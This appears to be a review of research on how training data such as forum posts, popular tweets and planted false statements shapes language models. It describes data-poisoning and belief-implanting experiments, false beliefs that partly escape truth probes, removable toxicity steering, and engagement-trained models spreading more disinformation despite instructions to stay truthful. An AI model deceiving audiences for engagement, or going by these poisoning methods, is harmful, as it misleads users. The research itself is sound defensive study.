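
Developers can steer a model by shifting its activity along one direction while it writes, but this also changes its activity along any overlapping direction. A shift of size *α* along *v*ᵢ moves the activity by *α*(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ) along *v*ⱼ. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, a shift of 10 away from toxicity changes the harmless concept by 8. With an overlap of 0.2, the change is only 2, so the developer can steer more strongly without damaging other abilities.

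The researchers first trained tiny networks on artificial sequences with 12 features, which the networks had to represent in only four dimensions. With these numbers, the largest overlap between any two features' directions must be at least √[(12 − 4)/(11 × 4)] ≈ 0.43. When some features were rare in the training data, their directions overlapped more with others. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, this overlap fell sharply towards the average for the rest. Toxicity may be one such rare feature in a heavily filtered corpus.

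They then trained versions of OLMo-1B with between 0 and 25% 4chan text, training each version twice. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so a loss of clean text can't explain the results. However, models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. The extra text could help explain why a moderate amount of 4chan text improved MMLU scores. That improvement would be weak evidence anyway, because models this small usually score only slightly above guessing on MMLU.

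The evidence on how well models recognize toxicity is better. The team trained probes on each attention head, a small component of the model, to tell toxic from harmless statements. With 25% 4chan text, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more heads had very accurate probes. Steering relies on those heads. However, probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement, the overlap between toxicity and other concepts. The experiment didn't measure directly whether that overlap shrank, because nobody can list all the concepts in a real model.

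The researchers then steered each model away from toxicity through its 30 best heads. Without steering, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. With strong steering, toxicity fell at first as the share of 4chan text rose, then increased again. Some 4chan text therefore made the steered models less toxic than training on C4 alone, but too much removed this benefit. The researchers tested a 25% share of 4chan text only to make sure their range included the best amount, and they don't recommend using that much.

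The benefit depends on the steering staying in place. Li, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that post-training tends to bypass, rather than remove, the mechanism that produces toxic text, and that people can easily reactivate this mechanism. Someone who downloaded such a model and turned off the steering would have a model more toxic than one trained on C4 alone.

### Would the same work for false claims?

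These experiments tested toxicity, and there are reasons to doubt that the result applies to false claims. An insult is usually recognisable from its wording, but a false claim can have the same wording and style as a true one. Training on more insults also doesn't change what the model learns about a subject such as vaccines, whereas adding documents that repeat a false claim about vaccines raises that claim's share of the documents on the subject. The model may then learn the claim itself instead of learning to recognise falsehood.

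Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with small networks offers some support for the idea, since a truth signal could help the networks only if some of their training text was false. But the false answers were random, so no single one was more common than the true answer, whereas a popular myth can be.

A developer could stay closer to that experiment by adding false claims only on subjects where true documents clearly outnumber them, then testing whether steering also helps on other subjects. Researchers first used the steering method to make models more truthful, so the tools for this test exist. The result would depend on whether the model represents falsehood in general or only the false claims it has seen.

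### Opinions

Forum text also affects models' opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained existing models further on partisan Reddit and news text and measured how the models' political leanings shifted on a social and an economic axis. They conclude that models have political leanings that reinforce the polarisation in their pretraining text.

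Continual pretraining on one-sided text is a much stronger intervention than including a few percent of forum posts in a mixed corpus. From a mixed corpus, a model can learn the opinions of several communities and use the prompt's style to choose among them, as it can with facts.

A quality filter can shift the balance between those communities. If it removes more posts from a forum that opposes a tax than from one that supports it, the model's default opinion will move towards support, even though the filter doesn't select posts by their position on the tax. A political questionnaire given to the model would measure a mixture of this default and whatever the wording of the questions suggests about the speaker.

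A model's political leanings can also affect how it handles facts. Feng and colleagues built hate speech and misinformation detectors on politically biased models, and the bias carried over into the detectors' predictions. A developer who cleans a corpus with such a detector could therefore remove false claims from one political side more reliably than from the other, and pass that difference on to the next model trained on the corpus.

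## What happens to a model trained on the most popular posts?

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, trained four chat models further on short, popular posts from Twitter (now X). "Brain rot" is slang for what trivial online content supposedly does to people's minds. The researchers selected posts directly by their engagement counts, whereas votes influenced the training text in the DCLM comparison only through a classifier. The models did worse on science questions and long-text tests than they did after the same amount of training on long, less popular posts.

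### Two definitions of junk

The first definition uses engagement and length. A post's popularity is the sum of its likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Junk posts had a popularity above 500 and were under 30 tokens long. Control posts had a popularity of 500 or less and were over 100 tokens long. (The appendix calls the control posts "nonviral", which it defines elsewhere as a popularity of zero, so the cutoff is uncertain.)

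The second definition uses each post's content instead of the counts. GPT-4o-mini labelled each post junk or high-quality. Its instructions listed conspiracy theories, unsupported claims, clickbait, spam and boasts about exotic holidays as junk, and accurate, thoughtful or educational posts as high-quality.

These definitions select quite different posts. The version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference reports a correlation of only 0.065 between popularity and the quality label, compared with 0.463 between length and the label. GPT-4o-mini's quality labels are also rough. Three people labelled 141 of the posts and agreed with the model on 107 (76%), but they judged 16 of the 53 posts it had labelled junk to be high-quality.

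Long control posts were scarce, so each condition used only 1.22 million tokens. Dolma contains about 73,000 times as much Reddit text. The paper reports that the posts came from a collection of one million, which is inconsistent with its other figures. Only 2.84% of posts had a popularity above 500, so a million posts would include 28,400 of them. At under 30 tokens each, they would supply less than 0.85 million tokens, short of the 1.22 million used, so the collection was probably larger.

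### Results for Llama 3 8B

All four models had already been through post-training. Xing and colleagues trained each one on the tweets for three passes, using ordinary next-token prediction. They then repeated instruction tuning with 5,000 examples from the set used to train Alpaca, because training on raw tweets had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. For comparison, they also tuned the original models on the same 5,000 examples without any tweets.

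The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B with the engagement-based definition. ARC-Challenge consists of hard grade-school science questions, which the model had to answer step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. The risk score is GPT-4o's rating of how harmful the model's replies to dangerous requests were, and the psychopathy score comes from a multiple-choice personality test.

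| Extra training text | ARC-Challenge | RULER | Risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| 0% junk (all control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

ARC-Challenge scores fell steadily as the share of junk rose, and RULER scores fell or stayed level at every step. This pattern makes it less likely that the declines came from a chance difference between two batches of text. The scores in the other two columns changed less regularly. The control text alone raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total increase.

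The paper reports two sets of results for the mixtures that include control text. The ARC-Challenge score at 0% junk is 74.9 in the main table and abstract, but the appendix gives the 72.1 shown here and uses it in later comparisons. Most of the differences between the two sets are small, but the risk score at 20% junk is 91.6 in the main table and 68.6 in the appendix. Either the control text changed between the two sets or the risk score varies widely from run to run.

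Posts that GPT-4o-mini judged to be junk did less harm. Training only on these posts instead of only on high-quality ones lowered the ARC-Challenge score from 76.6 to 67.7 and the RULER score from 93.8 to 86.2. Replacing a fifth of the junk with high-quality posts raised the scores to 77.6 and 92.9.

### The other three models

| Model | ARC-Challenge: control | ARC-Challenge: junk | RULER: control | RULER: junk | Psychopathy: control | Psychopathy: junk |
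|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 57.2 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 | 31.4 | 67.8 | 47.6 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 86.4 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

All four models scored lower on both ability tests when trained on engagement-selected junk than when trained on control text. If the two texts were equally good, all four models would score higher with the control text on a given test only one time in 16. The size of the effect varied a lot. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B lost 15 points, while the others lost between 4 and 7. On RULER, Qwen3 4B lost less than one point.

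The personality result got much of the attention. In October 2025, before the study had been peer-reviewed, Fortune (2025) reported that junk text brought out a model's "darkest traits", including psychopathy. That description fits Llama 3 8B, but in the other three models the psychopathy score rose by less than 8 points relative to the control. Qwen3 4B scored 21.5 before it was trained on any tweets and a tenth of that after training on junk.

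Xing and colleagues summarise the four models with Hedges' *g*, a measure of effect size. For two groups of four, the standard formula is

*g* ≈ 0.87 × (difference between the group averages) / (standard deviation within the groups),

where 0.87 corrects for the small groups. They call an effect above 0.3 non-trivial and report such effects for reasoning and long texts. The figures in the table give 0.56 for RULER but only 0.26 for ARC-Challenge. In any case, the standard deviation here mostly reflects how much weaker the 0.5-billion-parameter model is than the rest, which has nothing to do with junk. The consistent direction across models is more informative than *g*, though four models from two families can't show how a fifth would react.

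### Separating popularity from length

Since the junk posts were both popular and short, the team also trained Llama 3 8B on posts selected by one feature at a time. They compared posts with engagement above 500 to posts with none, and posts under 30 tokens to posts over 100. The table shows how each score changed from control to junk.

| Posts selected by | ARC-Challenge | RULER | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
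| Popularity | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Length | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |

On ARC-Challenge, the model scored 70.7 after training on the ignored posts and 54.1 after training on the popular ones. Popularity was a better indicator of the effect than length on only one of the three tests, although it is the better indicator according to the paper's abstract. Length mattered more for long texts and much more for the risk score.

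The popularity result is still surprising, because popularity barely correlated with tweet length (0.076). The training data also didn't include like counts, so popularity could affect the model only through differences in the text. Popular posts may cover different topics, or come from celebrities and brands with distinctive styles. Xing and colleagues note that a badly written post can become popular because an influential account posted it.

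The original junk set was more negative and angrier than the control set, and used "I" and similar words more often. It was not more repetitive, with about the same variety of words and fewer exact duplicates (5.1% of posts, compared with 14.1% in the control set). The two sets also differ in length, so the comparison doesn't show what popular tweets have in common. To find out, someone would have to match popular and ignored tweets by topic and author and train on each set.

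### Skipped reasoning

GPT-4o-mini categorized the ARC-Challenge errors of two models, one trained on short, popular posts and the other on posts selected only for being short. Many of the wrong answers included no reasoning, although the models were prompted to give it.

| | Short posts | Short and popular posts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of 1,172 | 402 | 501 |
| No reasoning | 29.8% | 74.8% |
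| Reasoning without a plan | 35.9% | 10.6% |
| Factual error in the reasoning | 33.3% | 11.8% |

Xing and colleagues use this comparison to answer the objection that short training texts simply teach a model to write short answers. Brevity seems to be part of the cause, because the model trained on short posts also skipped reasoning in about 120 of its wrong answers. But the model trained on posts that were both short and popular did so in about 375.

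The number of factual errors, by contrast, fell from about 134 to 59. This was because the model wrote less reasoning in which GPT-4o-mini could find a false statement, not because it had become more knowledgeable.

A model that skips its reasoning steps may have lost the ability to reason, or it may only have stopped writing the steps down. When the team didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, the ARC-Challenge score was still 4.6 points lower after training on junk than after training on control text (41.6 versus 46.2), so the missing steps can't explain all of the damage. But the gap was 14.9 points when the team did ask for step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the missing steps explain a large part of it.

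The team also gave the junk-trained model criticism of its answers and asked it to revise them. It made more errors when it wrote the criticism itself. It improved when GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism, and after six rounds it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is not limited to the format of the answers. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so the improvement may have come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge as much as from the reminder to reason.

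### Partial recovery

More instruction tuning repaired some of the damage. The team increased the number of Alpaca examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The junk-trained model's gap to the original model shrank as follows:

| Test | Gap with 5,000 examples | Gap in the best case |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, step by step | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| RULER | 22.9 | 9 |
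| Risk | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Further training on control tweets helped less. The tests don't rule out that a better repair would work, though Xing and colleagues describe the damage as deeply internalised. Alpaca's examples are mostly short answers by an older language model, a poor substitute for the much larger post-training that Meta had given Llama 3. Training on them may even do harm. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B's score on ARC-Challenge seems to have fallen from 53.2 to 47.5 after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples and no tweets. That 5.7-point loss is bigger than the 4.6-point gap between junk and control.

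### How much of the decline comes from popularity?

Training a finished chat model on almost any raw text can make it worse, so the team ran two more comparisons, one with the same amount of text from C4, a web corpus, and one with randomly chosen tweets.

| Extra training text for Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge, step by step | RULER | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, less popular tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
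| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Xing and colleagues argue that the training procedure alone can't explain the decline, because training on C4, a dataset of ordinary web pages, did less harm than training on junk. This is convincing for RULER, where scores fell 3.6 points with C4 and 22.9 with junk. On ARC-Challenge, though, C4 lowered the score by 10.6 points, which is just over half the drop from junk and more than the drop from the long tweets.

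The researchers take the result for random tweets as a sign that the problem could also affect developers who scrape Twitter without selecting particular tweets. The result also limits how much of the decline popularity can explain, because random tweets alone caused 17.5 of the 22.9 points lost on RULER. For a developer who has decided to train on tweets and is considering a popularity cutoff, random tweets are the right comparison. Compared with them, the short, popular tweets lowered scores by another 5.4 points on RULER and 9.6 on ARC-Challenge.

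Popularity probably explains some of that extra decline. Across the separate experiments, the model trained on ignored tweets scored 70.7 on ARC-Challenge, the one trained on random tweets 66.8, and the one trained on popular tweets 54.1. RULER scores fell in the same order. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the order is more reliable than the exact gaps.

The damage also depends on the learning rate, which the developer sets to control how strongly each batch of text changes the model. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap between control and junk on RULER shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the usual rate, the model scored 40.3 after control text and 11.6 after junk, so it lost most of its ability to handle long texts even when trained on the control tweets. The number of passes mattered less, since the gap was already 19 points after one pass at the usual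 rate.

A larger model, Llama 3 70B, also scored lower on ARC-Challenge after training on junk tweets, falling from 57.8 to 52.7. The team did not train it on control text, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the junk rather than from training on tweets in general.

### From tweets to a pretraining corpus

In pretraining, a model sees popular posts mixed with trillions of other tokens, and it has not yet learned any chat behaviour that it could lose. Xing and colleagues reply to this objection that they never meant to simulate pretraining from scratch. They study continual pretraining, in which a developer updates a finished model on newly collected text. Popular posts can make up a large share of such an update even if they are a small share of the web.

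They add that social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of The Pile, so it isn't negligible in pretraining either. That total appears to include OpenWebText2, whose pages Reddit users linked to but mostly didn't write. A source's share of a mixture is also a poor guide to its effect. In the 4chan experiment, small models trained from scratch on C4 mixed with moderate amounts of 4chan posts showed no comparable decline.

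Xing and colleagues chose Twitter because it has short posts, viral content and public engagement counts. They warn against applying the results to all social media, citing Reddit as a site with longer arguments and threaded discussions, and leave comparisons between platforms to future work. A cutoff of 3 votes on Reddit comments over 500 characters, like the one used for Dolma, selects text that is almost the opposite of what they classed as junk.

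The study also did not test whether the models learned to treat false claims as true. ARC-Challenge covers school science, RULER tests whether a model can find information in its prompt, and the other tests measure harmful compliance and personality. A model could lose 15 points on ARC-Challenge by skipping its reasoning without repeating more myths than before, or learn a popular myth without scoring lower on any of these tests. GPT-4o-mini's junk label included conspiracy theories and misinformation, but the team says it can't isolate their effect from that of the other junk, such as spam and holiday boasts. Researchers could test directly whether models learn false claims by asking a model about claims in the tweets before and after training, and comparing its answers on popular and ignored false claims.

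### Training a model to win engagement

A developer can also train a model to write posts that an audience will like. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models optimised to succeed with simulated audiences in three settings.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
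| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The rise in disinformation on social media must be relative, meaning that a rate of 1 post in 100 would become almost 3 in 100. Disinformation rose even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou conclude that current safeguards are fragile. The audiences were simulated, so the gains may not carry over to real readers.

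This kind of training makes engagement the target, so the model can learn to exaggerate more often than its pretraining text does. Pretraining on popular posts uses engagement only to select the text, and a model that matches that text exaggerates only as often as the posts that passed the cutoff. If exaggerated posts get 20 likes on average and sober ones get 10, a model trained to maximize likes gets the most by exaggerating every time, even if its pretraining text rarely did.

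The resulting falsehoods may also be weak evidence about the model's pretraining prior. A model trained for engagement could still answer a plain question truthfully and write the false version only for an audience that rewards it. *Moloch's Bargain* is therefore evidence about how an engagement target changes what a model writes. Testing how popular text affects what a model treats as true requires experiments that put false claims into the training text.

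## How much false text changes a model's answers, and what else changes?

Researchers can put a known amount of false text into a model's training data and compare the result with a model trained on accurate text. Security researchers call this data poisoning because an attacker could do the same thing. Next-token training treats a planted falsehood and an honest mistake the same way, so these experiments are also evidence about ordinary misinformation.

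Alber and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, after planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a short summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says that even a small amount could produce a model that endangers patients, and that common benchmarks may not reveal the problem. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, describes a study, apparently the same one, in which small amounts of medical misinformation could make models give more harmful answers while still doing well on standard tests. Eric Oermann, whose team did the work, says in an article from his hospital, NYU Langone, that models are vulnerable because they rely so heavily on unverified text.

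### From 10% to 100% false statements

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of false statements in the training text and measured how often models repeated them. They took 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible wrong answer, such as "tiger" for the animal that runs fastest. They put the right and wrong versions into short texts that imitated social media, forums, news, encyclopedias and academic papers. They then continued next-token training on these texts for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

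| False share of the training texts | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

(The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which doesn't match these results.)

Another 25 to 35% of answers matched neither version. If you leave those out and take the middle of each range, the false version makes up about 10% of the remaining answers at the lowest dose, 43% at the 50% dose and over 80% at the highest. The answers roughly followed the proportions in the new text, as you would expect from a model trained to minimise its loss. Most of these facts had presumably appeared many times in the original pretraining data, but that gave the true version only a small advantage.

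The training text contained only these statements and no ordinary web pages, which could have slowed the change. The model's answer about a given fact tended to stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. With only false statements, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps. At four texts per step, that is fewer than 80 texts per fact if the texts were divided equally among the facts. Answers about familiar facts, such as the name of a hockey puck, changed more than answers about specialised ones.

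The side effects varied by test. Scores on HellaSwag, where a model picks the plausible continuation of an everyday scenario, fell sharply, much more than after the same kind of training on accurate statements. TruthfulQA scores mostly stayed the same, even though the models got dozens of simple facts wrong, because TruthfulQA doesn't cover those facts. The 7-billion-parameter model got better at formal logic, which is hard to explain.

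Early in training, the models could write coherent justifications for a false answer. Later they gave the same false answer followed by repeated text and fragments, which suggests that so much repetitive training text had harmed their writing in general, not only the accuracy of their answers.

### Direct answers and decisions

All of these results come from questions about the altered fact or from unrelated tests. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a false answer carries over to a decision that depends on it. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matched copies on the same text with the correct capitals.

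The models then played a guessing game. A board showed eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. Without seeing the whole board, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then picked the city that best fit the seven answers, so any difference in the choice came from the model's answers. The true and false capitals differed on four of the questions, so a single wrong answer couldn't change the result.

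The arrows in the table run from the copy trained on true statements to the one trained on false statements. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Model | False capital preferred on direct questions | False capital chosen in the game | True capital chosen in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
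| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Training on false text raised false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, whereas a model that had fully replaced Paris with Berlin would choose Berlin almost every time. The game tolerates a single mistake, which explains part of the gap, but individual answers also fell short of full replacement. On a question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model gave the false answer on 42% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% for the copies trained on true statements.

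The direct questions probably exaggerate the change. The models complete sentences much like those in their training text, so they may mostly have learned how that kind of sentence ends. A fact also counts as false whenever a model gives the false capital a higher probability than the true one, however small the margin.

The training text for the two smallest models contained 465 true statements about each of the eleven altered countries, plus either 500 or 1,000 false ones. With 1,000, 68% of the statements were false, and the false capital won every direct comparison with the true one. With 500, 52% were false, and the false capital won 18 of 33 comparisons. In the smallest model, preferences had moved from near certainty to almost a tie, whichever capital won. The per-token scores correspond to a preference for the false capital of about 46% where the true capital still won and 57% where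 the false one did.

So a correct direct answer doesn't rule out an effect from false text. In the same runs of the smallest model, 63 boards changed from the true capital to the false one, and 26 of those concerned facts the model still got right when asked directly. Retraining on true statements with a different random seed changed only about 3 boards in this way.

False training also led to choices that were neither the true capital nor the false one. For example, if some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may select Madrid. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10, so counting only those choices would miss more than half of its extra errors.

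MMLU, a broad benchmark, showed almost none of this. Qwen3.5 9B scored 4.4 points lower after training on false capitals than before, but only 0.3 points lower than the copy trained on true ones, a difference well within chance. After training on false statements about the spleen, it scored 8.0 points lower than before and 0.2 points lower than the copy trained on true statements. Almost all of the decline therefore came from training on narrow, repetitive text. Even if each of eleven false capitals made the model miss one more of MMLU's 14,042 questions, its score would drop by less than 0.1 points.

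False text can also keep affecting a model's decisions after the model has relearned the right answer. In one version of the experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements with false ones, then retrained the models on the truth. Afterwards the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but chose it in only 10.8% of games, slightly below chance. These models' yes-or-no answers had become almost unrelated to the question, and they rarely chose the false capitals. Copies that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same retraining. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they do on the web, accuracy after retraining was 82.7%, with no consistent difference from the copies without false training.

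### The Australian bushfire posts

As an example of real misinformation, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Both the number and the offence were wrong. Police said they had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

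The researchers further trained a small Qwen model on ordinary text mixed with 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the tokens. (The model is Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix.) They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. Each condition had three training runs with twelve prompts per run, for a total of 36 answers.

Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. The count varied from 2 to 8 of 12 between runs, so the exact rate is uncertain, but every run was above both controls. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. Only seven repeated the false number, 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

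Tian and Rizoiu then wrote new passages that changed the number and the wording separately. Each row covers 12 answers.

| Number in the training passages | Wording | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | charges | 0 | 0 |
| 183 | charges | 0 | 5 |
| 24 | arrests for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | arrests for arson | 8 | 5 |

The model learned the two errors independently. A post with the right number but the wrong wording was enough for it to learn the story about arrests. Fact-checking a corpus by comparing only its figures with an official source would miss the error in such a post.

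Accurate text did not reliably produce accurate answers either. Models trained on the corrected posts misstated the number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the false posts (17). Models trained on neutral text did so in only 2 answers. The corrected posts apparently taught the models to talk about charges without teaching them the right number.

The model gave the false number, 183, less often as training continued, but related mistakes became more common. The researchers repeatedly asked how many people were charged and checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. Between an early checkpoint and the last one, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, while wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133. Neutral training also ended with 68 wrong results, often because the model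 answered 133 without having seen the posts, so much of the error came from something other than the misinformation. Corrected training ended with the fewest wrong results, 48.

### How deeply a false claim can take hold

The capital game suggests that training on false text can have fairly shallow effects. *Believe It or Not* found much deeper effects in Llama 3.3 70B. For each false claim, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 machine-written documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The machine-written documents included imitations of news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They described a world in which the claim was true, including its background and consequences.

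One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The trained model used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the 24 claims also persisted when the researchers challenged the model directly. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had contained something false. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The trained model often argued back. Giving Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, up to 1,200 extra tokens of reasoning made almost no difference.

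When the claim appeared in the prompt rather than the training text, the model used it in tasks but often stopped asserting it when challenged. A falsehood from the training text may therefore be harder to correct by challenging the model than one from a search result.

Implausible claims were harder to implant. After training on documents that gave gravity an inverse-cube law, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but could still point out the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Standard truth probes, applied to the model's internal activity, classified most implanted claims as true, but not the most absurd ones. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods distinguished most of them from real facts but missed the most plausible ones. Popular myths are plausible to many people, so they may be closer to the claims that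 were implanted most successfully.

The varied documents may explain why these claims carried over to new tasks much better than the false capitals, which the small Qwen models learned from five sentence patterns. *Believe It or Not* reports that training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of one text. But variety may not be enough, because in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted models' attitudes on directly related questions but not their behaviour in later tasks. A change in attitude on these contested social issues may have less obvious consequences for a task than a new oven temperature does.

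The results also depend on what counts as belief. The Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. The gravity example fits this view well, since the same model accepted the claim in one test and rejected it in another.

### How the doses compare with the web

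All these doses are far higher than a model would normally get in pretraining. The last row gives Jia and colleagues' estimates for a well-known myth.

| Training text | False share of all the text | Text that supports the true version |
|---|---|---|
| *Layer of Truth* | 10–100% | all the rest |
| Capitals, two smallest models | 21% or 35% of tokens | 465 statements per country |
| Bushfire posts | 1.76% of tokens | only related police figures |
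| *Believe It or Not* | 50% of documents | none added |
| Dolma, vaccines and autism | 0.001% of documents | about 100,000 documents |

About 46,000 documents in Dolma support the myth, slightly more than the 40,000 that implanted a claim in *Believe It or Not*. But Dolma also contains documents that oppose the myth and billions on other subjects, and the experiments don't show how much each of these dilutes the effect. If only the proportion of supporting documents among those on the subject matters, a model should learn the myth roughly in proportion to its 31% support ratio. If unrelated text also weakens the effect, the model should learn the myth less strongly than that.

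Evidence on whether false answers fade with further training is limited and mixed. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a poisoned model on text that left out the altered countries, false answers rose from 121 to 146 of 165. In the bushfire study, the false number did fade. Lowering the number of false bushfire passages from 100 to 25 had no clear effect, with 6 false assertions in 12 answers compared with 5 for the same run with 100 passages. That comparison rests on a single run, so it can't establish how the effect changes with the number of false passages.

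The order of the text also differs. In most of these experiments, researchers trained a finished model on a concentrated batch of false text and tested it soon afterwards. In pretraining, true and false versions are mixed together across trillions of tokens, and post-training follows. The closest experiment is in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which took a false or arbitrary side in specific comparisons, and still measured a bias towards that side after post-training.

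A model that follows the support ratios will favour the truth on most of Jia and colleagues' medical myths when asked directly. The capital game is a reason to test beyond direct questions, because some facts that the model got right when asked directly still led to more false choices. However, 52% of the statements about each country in that experiment were false, and nobody has run the game with a false share as low as 31%.

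## Can developers correct for these effects?

A vote cutoff can only keep or drop a post. Developers and researchers have also tried labeling each document with its source, rewriting it, checking its claims, and training the finished model to reject false claims.

### Source tags

A source tag is text, such as a web address, added to a training document to show where it comes from. Much of the interest in tags goes back to an experiment on how many facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and measured the stored knowledge in bits. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit.

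They then mixed the biographies with seven times as much junk, meaning text without useful knowledge. Each fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored only a twentieth as much as it had without junk. When every useful document began with the same special token, the model stored half as much as it had without junk. For a model with 100 million parameters, that is roughly 100 million bits without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the token. The model was never given the information that the token marked useful text. More repetition also helped. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the amount stored by the model trained on junk was within a factor of 1.3 of the amount stored after 100 exposures without junk.

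Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page. But their experiment measured how much knowledge the model stored, and the training data contained no popular myths for it to repeat.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested real domain names in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain before its text and calculated the loss only on the text. They left the domains out for the last 10%, because a model trained with them throughout did much worse without them. They evaluated their models on ten tasks, including TruthfulQA.

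| Training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model | Average of ten tasks | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, with stricter data selection | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, with 80 billion more tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| With domain names, 160 billion tokens | 56.7 | 38.5 |

With the tags, the model needed a third less training text, and they added almost no overhead. The evidence that they improve truthfulness is much weaker. TruthfulQA is a small test and the team trained each model once, so chance could move a score by a point or two. More text and stricter selection raised the score nearly as much as the tags did, so the tagged model may have been better trained without being better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

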